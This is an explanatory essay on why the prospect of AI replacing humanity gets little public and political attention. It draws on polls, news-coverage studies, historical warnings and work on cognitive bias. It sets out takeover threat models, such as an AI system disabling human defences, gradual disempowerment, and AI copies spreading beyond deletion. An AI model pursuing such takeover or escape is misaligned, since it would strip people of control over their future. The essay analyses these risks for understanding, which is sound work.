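# Why the replacement of humanity by AI has received little public and political attention

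## What successor-species scenarios are and what counts as neglect

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a successor species is a kind of being that replaces humanity as the dominant intelligence on Earth. AI systems do not breed or share genes, but writers use "species" loosely to compare this change to one dominant kind of animal giving way to another. The takeover is called succession or replacement. Writers have warned of it since 1863, but for most of that time few people outside small circles of novelists, philosophers and computer scientists paid attention.

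That is no longer quite true. Franzen remarked in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that anyone reading the headlines in September 2026 could have concluded that AI was about to wipe out humanity. But those headlines were about extinction and AI systems running out of control, neither of which is quite the same as replacement. Anyone who claims that the public or its leaders neglect the subject therefore has to specify the outcome, the date and the kind of attention.

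### Succession, extinction and loss of control

Extinction is the death of all humans, or the end of human reproduction, from any cause. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or direct powerful AI systems. Succession concerns who takes humanity's place, and it can happen with or without mass death.

| Outcome | Example | Do humans survive? | Does AI take humanity's place? |
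|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without a successor | Terrorists release an engineered pathogen. Everyone dies, and the data centres fail for want of maintenance. | No | No |
| Succession by force | An AI system with goals of its own disables human defences and kills or confines the population. | Few or none | Yes |
| Succession by slow displacement | Firms, ministries and armies hand over one task after another, until people live on allowances and decide nothing of consequence. | Yes | Yes |
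| Succession by consent | People come to think AI minds worthier than their own, stop having children and leave the planet to them. | Not for long | Yes |

Published scenarios tend to fit more than one of these rows. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several routes to "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. In one, governments program their drone fleets to retaliate when red lines are crossed, one automatic reprisal provokes another, and the drones keep fighting while the populations die. Nothing has to replace humanity in this scenario. In another, nobody intends harm. Robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber human voters and consumers, and solar panels cover farmland because they are more profitable than crops, until most people starve. This scenario starts as slow displacement and ends in extinction.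 The paper leaves out extinction through falling births, which is the most obvious route to succession by consent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has long warned of the violent version. Its current view, given in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), is that human extinction is the expected result if researchers use anything like present methods to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. As for consent, some people think the planet would be better off with intelligent AI systems than with humans, a position called successionism. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, mentions them in *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024). He disagrees with them.

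Loss of control does not correspond to any single row. If copies of an AI system spread across the internet and nobody could delete them, humans would have lost control of that system but would still run every farm, court and army. Humanity could also be replaced without first losing control, if people agreed to give up its place while they could still refuse.

### The gorilla problem

The best-known short argument for taking succession seriously comes from a TED talk by Russell (2017), *3 principles for creating safer AI*. Russell points out that millions of years ago the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to a more intelligent lineage, and he asks whether that was a good idea from the gorillas' point of view. Hemphill, reviewing Russell's book *Human Compatible*, quotes a later version in which Russell adds that the gorillas' ancestors did this by accident. Gorillas now live where humans leave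 them room, although hardly any human wants to harm them.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, spells out the reasoning behind the image. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. Humans have power over other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. Developers are trying to build systems more intelligent than humans, and no fundamental obstacle prevents them from succeeding.
3. Power is the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, so the more intelligent systems would have more of it.
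4. Humans would then have to keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves.

Russell doubts that developers will stop before the second step. He estimates that using general-purpose AI to give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living would have a present value of $13.5 quadrillion, far more than anyone now invests in the technology.

Russell worries about a highly competent system pursuing an objective that its designers specified badly, like King Midas getting exactly what he asked for. The argument does not require a machine that hates people or becomes conscious. In an interview with Woodson (2020) for the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York, Russell said that no one had come up with even a plausible story of how a less intelligent species could control a more intelligent one forever.

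The analogy is weak in one respect, because gorillas had no say in how humans turned out, whereas engineers choose what they build. Russell bases his hope on this difference. He wants engineers to build machines that stay uncertain about what people want, and so defer to them and accept being switched off. He also concedes that intelligence is not a single quantity, since a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan. The gorilla problem therefore supports a conditional claim that if developers build systems that outclass humans across the board, and keep giving them fixed objectives, humans will struggle to stay in charge. A sceptic can accept this and still think such systems are centuries away.

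### Losing influence without a machine revolt

In Russell's scenario, machines take control to achieve their objectives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence even if each AI system did what its users asked.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. It argues that this is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because the systems cannot run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen them do so. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. A coffee company has to please its customers because they have wages to spend, and they have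 wages because somebody needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. In what political scientists call rentier states, where the government can live on revenue from resources such as oil, it tends to depend less on its citizens and to answer to them less.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a firm that insists on human review of its decisions would lose ground to one that does not, and a government that relies on human officials and soldiers would fall behind a rival that automates. Workers would stop earning wages and paying taxes, and institutions would have less and less reason to look after them. This could happen without anyone planning it. The state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

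Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may be richer than before, but their share in decisions shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy, and they could go extinct as a result.

Relative disempowerment is the harder of the two to notice. Growth would be high and public services might improve, and in the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues plot, wages rise for a while before they collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. Reporters and legislators would have little to cite as evidence of it on any given day.

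The argument has its own weaknesses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The scenario also depends on people allowing it to happen while they can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to sway policy and opinion in favour of automation. That is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail.

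### Warnings from 1863 to 2023

On 13 June 1863, *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who signed himself "Cellarius". Butler wrote that humans were creating their own successors and would one day be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to treat people kindly for as long as they needed people to feed and repair them. He closed by proposing that humanity destroy all machines, and added that if this now seemed impossible, human servitude to machines had already begun.

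It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant his letter. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, records that commentators still disagree on whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory of evolution or criticise it. In 1865 Butler tried out the opposite view, that machines are extensions of the human body, and in 1872 he worked the material into his novel *Erewhon*. In 1879 George Eliot gave a fictional narrator much the same fear, and Butler thought she had copied it from him. By 1935 *The Press* was treating the letter as literary history, in an article preserved in the digital archive Papers Past that presented it as the source of ideas Butler later developed in *Erewhon*.

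Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised the possibility on BBC radio in May 1951. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he asked where humans would be if machines came to think more intelligently than they do, and compared the danger to being "superseded by the pig or the rat". He said people no longer worried about pigs and rats because they had lived with them for so long without the animals getting much cleverer. He considered the danger from machines closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and said it would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it arrived at all. He noted that speakers on the subject usually offered comfort by naming some human trait that no machine could ever imitate, and he declined to do so. In a Manchester lecture the same year, which Russell quotes, he said people should expect the machines "to take control" at some stage. Even admirers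 have been reluctant to take this literally. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called it "comic-strip stuff" in 2004.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. Joy feared robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that could copy themselves, and urged scientists to give up the most dangerous research. Coming from an industry insider, the essay set off a wide debate, but it did not produce the restraint he wanted. In 2003 the US Congress passed a law to expand research in nanotechnology, one of the three fields that worried him.

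The physicist Stephen Hawking reached a much larger audience in December 2014, when he answered a BBC question about the software he used to speak. He said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Imperial College London quoted more of his answer when it introduced a reply by the AI professor Murray Shanahan. Hawking had also said that humans could not compete "and would be superseded", so he was talking about succession as well as extinction. Reporters drew on science fiction films. Ingham and Mollard (2014), writing for the news agency AFP, led with the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and with *The Terminator*. Tsjeng (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, a piece for the magazine *Dazed*, ran under a line inviting "puny meat sacks" to embrace their true masters. Half a year later Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*,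 reported Russell's remark that the news media had been full of dire warnings from Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and that some mainstream AI researchers dismissed them.

The risk of extinction from AI became harder to dismiss on 30 May 2023, when industry leaders signed a one-sentence warning. The statement, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calls for the world to treat that risk as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said in a preamble that people can find it difficult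 to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to make this easier.

Other experts were not persuaded. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* quoted Yann LeCun of Meta, who said AI researchers mostly responded to prophecies of doom by "face palming", and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who thought such scenarios drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted the public to "be reassured" that the government was looking at the matter carefully.

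In March 2023, Musk and others signed an open letter asking whether to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The one-sentence statement that followed in May mentioned extinction but not replacement. A poll or news count that uses the May wording will measure worry about everyone dying and miss worry about slow displacement altogether.

### Four measures of attention

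Concern is what people express when a pollster asks whether a risk worries them. It is easy to express, since a respondent can say they are worried about every risk on the list. Salience is how high an issue ranks among people's priorities, and pollsters measure it best by asking respondents to name issues unprompted or choose among them. News coverage is the volume of reporting, whatever its tone, so the jokes about Hawking count as much as a serious editorial. The policy agenda is the short list of issues that officials are working on at a given time.

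These measures can give different results within a single week. At the end of May 2023, concern looked high in the United States, where the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The BBC described media coverage as having "snowballed" since March. The G7, a group of rich democracies, had just created a working group on AI, though its subject was AI in general rather than human extinction. None of this shows whether voters ranked the danger anywhere near prices or health care, so the subject could have been neglected in terms of salience even though it was getting coverage.

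"Elites" also needs careful use, because the word covers legislators, officials who draft and enforce rules, news editors, academics and company executives. In May 2023, several of the most powerful executives in AI and some of its most eminent academics said publicly that their field might cause human extinction. It would have been wrong to say that they ignored the danger, but this could still have been true of most legislators. A large share of the polls and news studies come from the United States, and their findings may not hold in Britain, China or India.

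The neglect has five competing explanations, though more than one could be true. People may misjudge the danger because they estimate risks from examples they remember, and humanity has never been replaced before. They may hold the common view that extinction would be terrible because of the deaths, and only slightly worse because future generations would never live. Legislators, editors and executives may keep quiet because they would lose money, votes or reputation by speaking up. The neglect may be justified, if the evidence for the danger is weak and more immediate problems deserve more attention. Finally, some people who have thought about replacement may not consider it a disaster if the successors are worthy.

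## How much attention the subject gets

All five explanations assume that the subject is neglected, but whether it is depends heavily on the measure. At the end of September 2026, nearly three in four Americans told pollsters they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In June, only 6% of American voters had put AI among their two most important issues.

### Concern

Many Americans thought AI might be harmful before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports three nationally representative surveys of US adults from the AIMS project. In late 2021, 69.2% of 1,232 respondents agreed that AI systems may be harmful to future generations, and 50.7% agreed that they may be harmful to "me personally". In spring 2023, the figures rose to 74.7% and 58.7% in a new sample of 1,169 people. Harm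 can mean anything from a lost job to a massacre, so these answers show only that many people were worried about AI before the recent headlines.

The same researchers asked about extinction between May and July 2023, when the one-sentence statement by industry leaders was recent news. Of 1,099 respondents, 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". That figure probably overstates how many people believed this, because respondents had to agree or disagree with a ready-made sentence, and some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. In the same survey, 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. It seems likely that many respondents had no worked-out forecast, although someone could consistently hold both views, for instance by expecting people to destroy each other with AI they control.

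Other wordings give quite different numbers. Anthis and colleagues used a question from the polling company YouGov about how concerned people were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". They found that 51.5% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 46% in YouGov's own poll. In October 2025 YouGov asked about likelihood instead, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters run by the American online magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June 2026, found that only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Fear is unlikely to have halved in eight months while AI kept advancing, so the questions and samples probably differ too much to compare.

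In September 2026, several news organisations ran polls within days of each other after current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic publicly warned that AI might kill everyone. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of respondents thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

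| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, May to July 2023 | 1,099 US adults | Agree or disagree: AI is likely to cause human extinction | 47.9% agree |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
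| Quinnipiac, 30 September 2026 (publication) | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

Headlines focused on the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk in the Politico poll. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* described all of them as afraid, while The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) kept closer to the question. Someone who sees a moderate risk may not be afraid, and only 37% chose one of the two higher answers. Still, some people who answered "moderate" may have had alarming estimates in mind. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that month that the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. A member of the public with the same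 estimate might well have chosen "moderate".

It is hard to tell whether September's news made people more worried, because pollsters worded the extinction question differently from poll to poll. Answers to the questions they did repeat changed little. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, a rise small enough that it could be due to chance.

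Opinion on the speed of AI development can be compared over a longer period. In mid-2023, 48.9% of AIMS respondents thought AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October 2026 that 64% thought so in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. But AIMS respondents could answer "not sure", and 18.6% did. Excluding them raises the 2023 figure to 60%, which removes most of the apparent rise. General unease about AI seems to have been high for years, though fear of extinction could have changed separately.

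Two polls found more concern about people using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own, which is the concern closer to succession. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using the models to harm others.

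The most common fear behind the high poll numbers is that people will misuse AI, which differs from succession because misuse could wipe out humanity without putting anything in its place. The 33% probably understates how many people fear a machine takeover, because Quinnipiac made people choose between the two fears and the CBS poll suggests that many hold both. But a headline number for "threat to human survival" combines the two, and probably reflects fear of other people more than fear of machines.

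Public concern about loss of control is clearer. About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could have rated every goal this highly, but only about half gave the same rating to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. About as many gave it to protecting the country's workforce as to human control.

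The AP interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, who brought up *The Terminator* unprompted and said that people relate to it. His main worry, though, was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Losing paid work is an early stage of slow displacement, so Theusch was in a sense worried about the beginning of succession. But he was talking about trucks, and a poll that records fear for jobs can't show whether anyone has also thought about AI replacing humanity.

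Party differences also depend on the question. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump's 2024 voters and 17% of those on the other side thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". Perhaps the broader question made people think of jobs, the environment and regulation, on which the parties already disagreed, while extinction had not yet become a partisan subject.

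These polls show that Americans have been concerned about extinction or loss of control since at least 2023. But none of the pollsters asked whether people expect AI to replace humanity, or whether they would mind if it did so without killing anyone. The closest question was in AIMS, where 62.9% of respondents in 2023 supported a ban on artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans. Such a ban would block the step that Russell's gorilla argument depends on, but people could support it for many reasons. All the samples were American, so they do not show how worried people are in Britain or India.

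### Salience

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 72.4% of respondents agreed that the safety of AI is "one of the most important issues in the world today", and 29.8% agreed with a similar statement about the welfare of robots. Respondents could agree without ranking either issue above any others, so the AI safety result is a measure of concern, although the word "important" makes it look like a measure of priorities.

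The Argument's poll of June 2026 is far more informative because it measured belief and priority in the same people. In the poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. The voters who thought extinction likely but did not list AI made up 25% of all voters, or more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

If a quarter of voters expected extinction but ranked other issues higher, only about 2% of voters both expected it and ranked AI near the top. That is about a third of the 6% who gave AI priority, though the fraction is approximate because of rounding and because 2% of this sample is only some 60 people. Even so, most voters who gave AI priority did not think it would probably kill everyone. Other worries seem to account for most of the priority that voters gave AI in June.

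Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. His evidence is that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI had already advanced the most. He also compares AI to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022.

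This is plausible for jobs but less comforting for extinction, since voters cannot change their priorities after it happens. If Jain is right, they would make preventing it a priority only after some smaller accident or visible signs of machines escaping control. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried in the same discussion that it might take a crisis.

The gap may have other explanations. Few respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI, and a voter who is frightened of AI but sees no difference between the parties has little reason to call it a top issue. Others may feel helpless. Theusch told the AP that there was nothing he could do to control AI. Some of the 27% may also not have really believed what they told the pollster, which would make the gap smaller. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, and each would call for a different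 remedy.

AI had become a larger electoral issue by the midterm elections of November 2026, but it is impossible to say how much of this was fear of extinction. In the exit poll, 23% of voters called "AI and data centers" crucial to their vote. By then, data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, had caused local disputes in many places. Reuters described neighbours angry about the noise and politicians under pressure over it. In an AP poll that Common Dreams reported in September, about 60% of voters favoured limits on new data centres, and worries about water supplies and electricity prices crossed party lines.

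A voter who wanted to keep a data centre out of the county and a voter who feared human extinction would have chosen the same answer in the exit poll. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, a commentary on the Politico poll, argues that fear of extinction and hostility to data centres are separate kinds of opposition with the same target. If so, the exit poll counted them together. The 23% is best taken as an upper limit on the share of voters for whom extinction was crucial, and the true share could be much smaller. It also cannot be compared with the 6% from June to show a rise, because naming an issue among one's top two is a much stricter test than calling it crucial.

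Preferences about policy don't provide the missing evidence either. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the opposite. This shows what people prefer when asked, but not that they would give up lower prices or better health care for it.

So the US public did give little priority to extinction from AI, at least up to June 2026. Whether that is still true after the events of September is unclear. There is no evidence on replacement specifically, but if 6% of voters prioritized AI as a whole, the share motivated mainly by the prospect of a successor species must have been tiny.

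### News coverage

News studies can count what reporters wrote, which avoids the problem of people agreeing with whatever a pollster suggests. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos searched GDELT, a database of online news, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They used 40 keywords, including "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". After discarding press-release sites and articles behind paywalls, they had 31,252 articles from six countries.

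The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarise each negative effect in a sentence. This left 12,385 articles with at least one harm or risk. The model then sorted each sentence into one of seven categories from the MIT Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. When the researchers labelled 300 of the sentences by hand, the model's labels matched theirs well, with a score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

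The shares below are percentages of the articles that mention some harm or risk. One article can count in several rows.

| Risk category | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
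| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

The 20% for "AI system safety" in the United States covers much more than articles about AI running amok. The category includes AI pursuing its own goals against human interests and AI with dangerous capabilities, but also systems that work badly, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and the question of whether AI deserves rights. A story about a medical program that misreads scans would count. Allaham and colleagues found that, within this category, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about weaknesses such as ChatGPT's flimsy guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote more about AI annihilating humankind or taking control of civilisation.

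The percentages also overstate how much attention the subject gets, because they are shares of only the articles classed as covering risks. There were about 2,400 of these across the six countries, less than 8% of the 31,252 articles the researchers downloaded. Many of the others didn't mention harm at all. Almost two thirds of the articles with risks came from American outlets and only 206 from South African ones, so differences between the countries with fewer articles deserve little weight.

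Different parts of slow displacement fall under different categories in the table. "Loss of human agency and autonomy", meaning that people hand over key decisions to AI or lose the ability to shape their own lives, falls under human-computer interaction, the least covered category in every country. That category also includes people trusting chatbots too much. Lost jobs, concentrated power, the falling value of human effort, and competition that pushes firms to adopt AI too fast fall under the socioeconomic category, which had the most coverage in the United States and South Africa. Reporters were covering many of the changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the categories don't show how often anyone connected these changes and suggested that humans might end up without influence.

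*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study by the same team, used similar methods for the same period but widened the search to 27 countries. It also gave "existential risks" their own category, defined as the extinction of humanity or the collapse of civilisation because of AI. Of 16,312 articles that mentioned a negative effect of AI, 7.24% mentioned existential risks. Societal risks such as job losses and election fakes appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks such as breaches of privacy in 32.9%.

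The 7.24% may be somewhat too high. In the written instructions for GPT-4o, the definition of existential risks repeats the one for unequal access to AI, apparently by a copying mistake. The model seems to have relied on the category's name instead. On a test set, it identified 95% of the 38 statements that the researchers had labelled existential, but a quarter of the statements it gave that label did not belong. Correcting for both kinds of error would lower the figure to about 6%, if the rest of the articles resemble the test set. Extinction and collapse make up less than 3% of everything the team downloaded about AI.

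Whether this is neglect depends on the comparison. Existential risks received almost four times as much coverage as the environmental costs of AI (1.86%), and nearly as much as child abuse material, hate speech and other dangerous content combined (8.29%). Allaham and colleagues call it a small but not entirely insignificant part of the reporting, and think editors preferred harms that were already happening. A share of 6 or 7% looks very small given what is at stake if the warnings are right, though a sceptic could fairly call it generous for something that has never occurred.

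The share of articles mentioning existential risks varied only modestly by region. It was 9.0% in Europe, similar in the Middle East, 6.7% in North America, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned these risks more often than left-leaning ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%. But the sample included only English-language articles, so "Europe" mostly means Britain and Ireland, and the study has no data from Latin America.

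These counts stop in October 2024, almost two years before extinction became front-page news. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 69% of respondents said they had kept up with reports that leading AI firms wanted slower development and stricter oversight, according to The Straits Times. People may exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and a story about companies asking for a slowdown is not quite a story about extinction. Even so, the press clearly covered the danger that month, and many Americans heard about it.

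Neither study has a category for replacement. An article suggesting that AI might take humanity's place while people lived on in comfort could have fallen under existential risks, human-computer interaction or economic harm, depending on the sentence the model wrote to describe it. The counts therefore don't measure how common the idea was in the news.

### The policy agenda

Official attention is harder to measure. Counting how often legislators mention AI would have the same problem as the exit poll, since a speech about a data centre's water supply would count as much as one about extinction. Legislators can also mention a subject without putting it on the agenda.

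By September 2026, some political figures in the United States had at least taken up the risks of extinction and loss of control. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. He and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, headlined a forum in Washington where speakers called for much tougher oversight. Sanders complained there that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. Reuters noted that little federal action had followed such calls, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

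Legislators had public support for regulating AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. But few voters had ranked AI among their top issues in June, so members of Congress could ignore that majority at little risk.

Politicians may also fail to act on a subject they have considered. President Trump rejected the idea of a ban on the grounds that the United States should lead the AI race. He had evidently heard the argument and disagreed with it, which a strict definition of neglect would not cover. If Sanders's complaint is fair, "neglect" better describes Congress, at least before 2026. But this evidence, a few American events and one senator's opinion, is much more limited than the evidence from polls and newspapers.

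The proposals did less to address slow displacement. A ban on superintelligence would prevent a system far cleverer than people from seizing control, but the systems that gradually replace workers and officials might fall short of any legal definition of superintelligence. That gradual replacement could therefore continue even if the Sanders bill passed.

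## The view that people underrate dangers they have never seen

In June 2026, only about a quarter of American voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, and hardly any of those voters put AI among their top issues. One explanation for both facts is that people rely heavily on memory and feeling to judge probabilities, and a disaster that has never happened gives them little of either. If this is right, even attentive, well-meaning and reasonably well-informed people could underrate the danger.

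Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the case at length in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). The chapter describes about ten known errors of judgement and how each would affect someone thinking about the end of humanity. It covers global disasters in general, with AI as one example among several.

### Judging by what comes to mind

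The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 by asking people whether a word taken at random from an English text is more likely to start with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people wrongly chose the first letter. Words like "rope", "road" and "river" come to mind more easily than words like "park" and "word" because it is hard to search memory for words by their third letter.

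The same habit affects estimates of danger. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people judged that accidents kill about as many people as disease, although disease kills about 16 times as many. They also thought murder caused more deaths than diabetes. A year later, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted reports of deaths in two newspapers and compared them with the errors in people's estimates. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match, so people tended to overestimate the causes of death that the newspapers covered most.

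Yudkowsky uses floods to extend the argument from rare events to unprecedented ones. People on flood plains often refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. The geographer Robert Kates, who studied them in 1962, concluded that they were "prisoners of their experience" and treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst they needed to worry about. Dams and levees can make this worse. They stop small floods, so people feel safe and build on the plain, and when a large flood comes, it destroys so much that average yearly damage rises. Yudkowsky infers that people don't learn from small hazards to expect large ones. By the same reasoning, someone whose worst experience of AI is a chatbot inventing a court case may take that as roughly the worst AI can do.

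On this view, people tend to underestimate the chance of an extinction because nobody remembers one. The journalist Bryan Walsh drew the same conclusion in a 2019 book on existential risks. According to Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, Walsh holds that people treat such threats as unreal because they have never experienced them.

This view is plausible, but it goes beyond what the experiments tested. In the studies of letters and causes of death, every answer had examples, and people found some easier to recall than others, whereas human extinction has never happened. The flood research comes closest to testing the view, but people on flood plains have usually seen some kind of flood, and they may have other reasons for not buying insurance, such as expecting the government to cover their losses.

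### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, extended the point about experience to whole societies. He called the problem "the tragedy of the uncommons", also the title of Wiener (2016). The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which herders or fishing fleets ruin a shared resource because each of them gains by taking more. People get warnings of overfishing, such as shrinking catches and rising prices, and communities often agree on limits before the fish are gone. In his 2005 review of the judge Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, Wiener pointed out that an asteroid or an engineered plague may give no such warning before it strikes.

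Wiener developed this in a lecture of the same title at Cambridge in 2017. He argued that the best reason for taking precautions against rare catastrophes is that societies can't learn from experience of them. Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason, since people can safely learn about many uncertain risks by trial and error. He also made the testable prediction that experts will worry more than the public about "uncommons" risks, because experts can work from theory and models while everyone else relies on memory. The reverse tends to be true of familiar frightening risks.

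### Judging by feeling

People also judge the risks of a thing by their general feeling about it, a habit called the affect heuristic. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000 by telling participants about only the risks or only the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were large judged the risks to be smaller, and those who learned that the risks were high thought less of the benefits. The effect was much stronger when participants had to answer quickly.

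Professional investors do something similar. In a 2001 study by Yoav Ganzach, analysts who rated unfamiliar stocks expected the ones they judged good to bring high returns at low risk. Among stocks they knew well, they expected the riskier ones to bring higher returns, as economic theory predicts.

Yudkowsky admits he made this mistake about AI. He once expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology, and it caused him "not the least anxiety". After working through the details, he still expected the benefits, but he came to think that the most powerful technologies also carried the most difficult risks. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot could easily expect the benefits without ever working through the risks.

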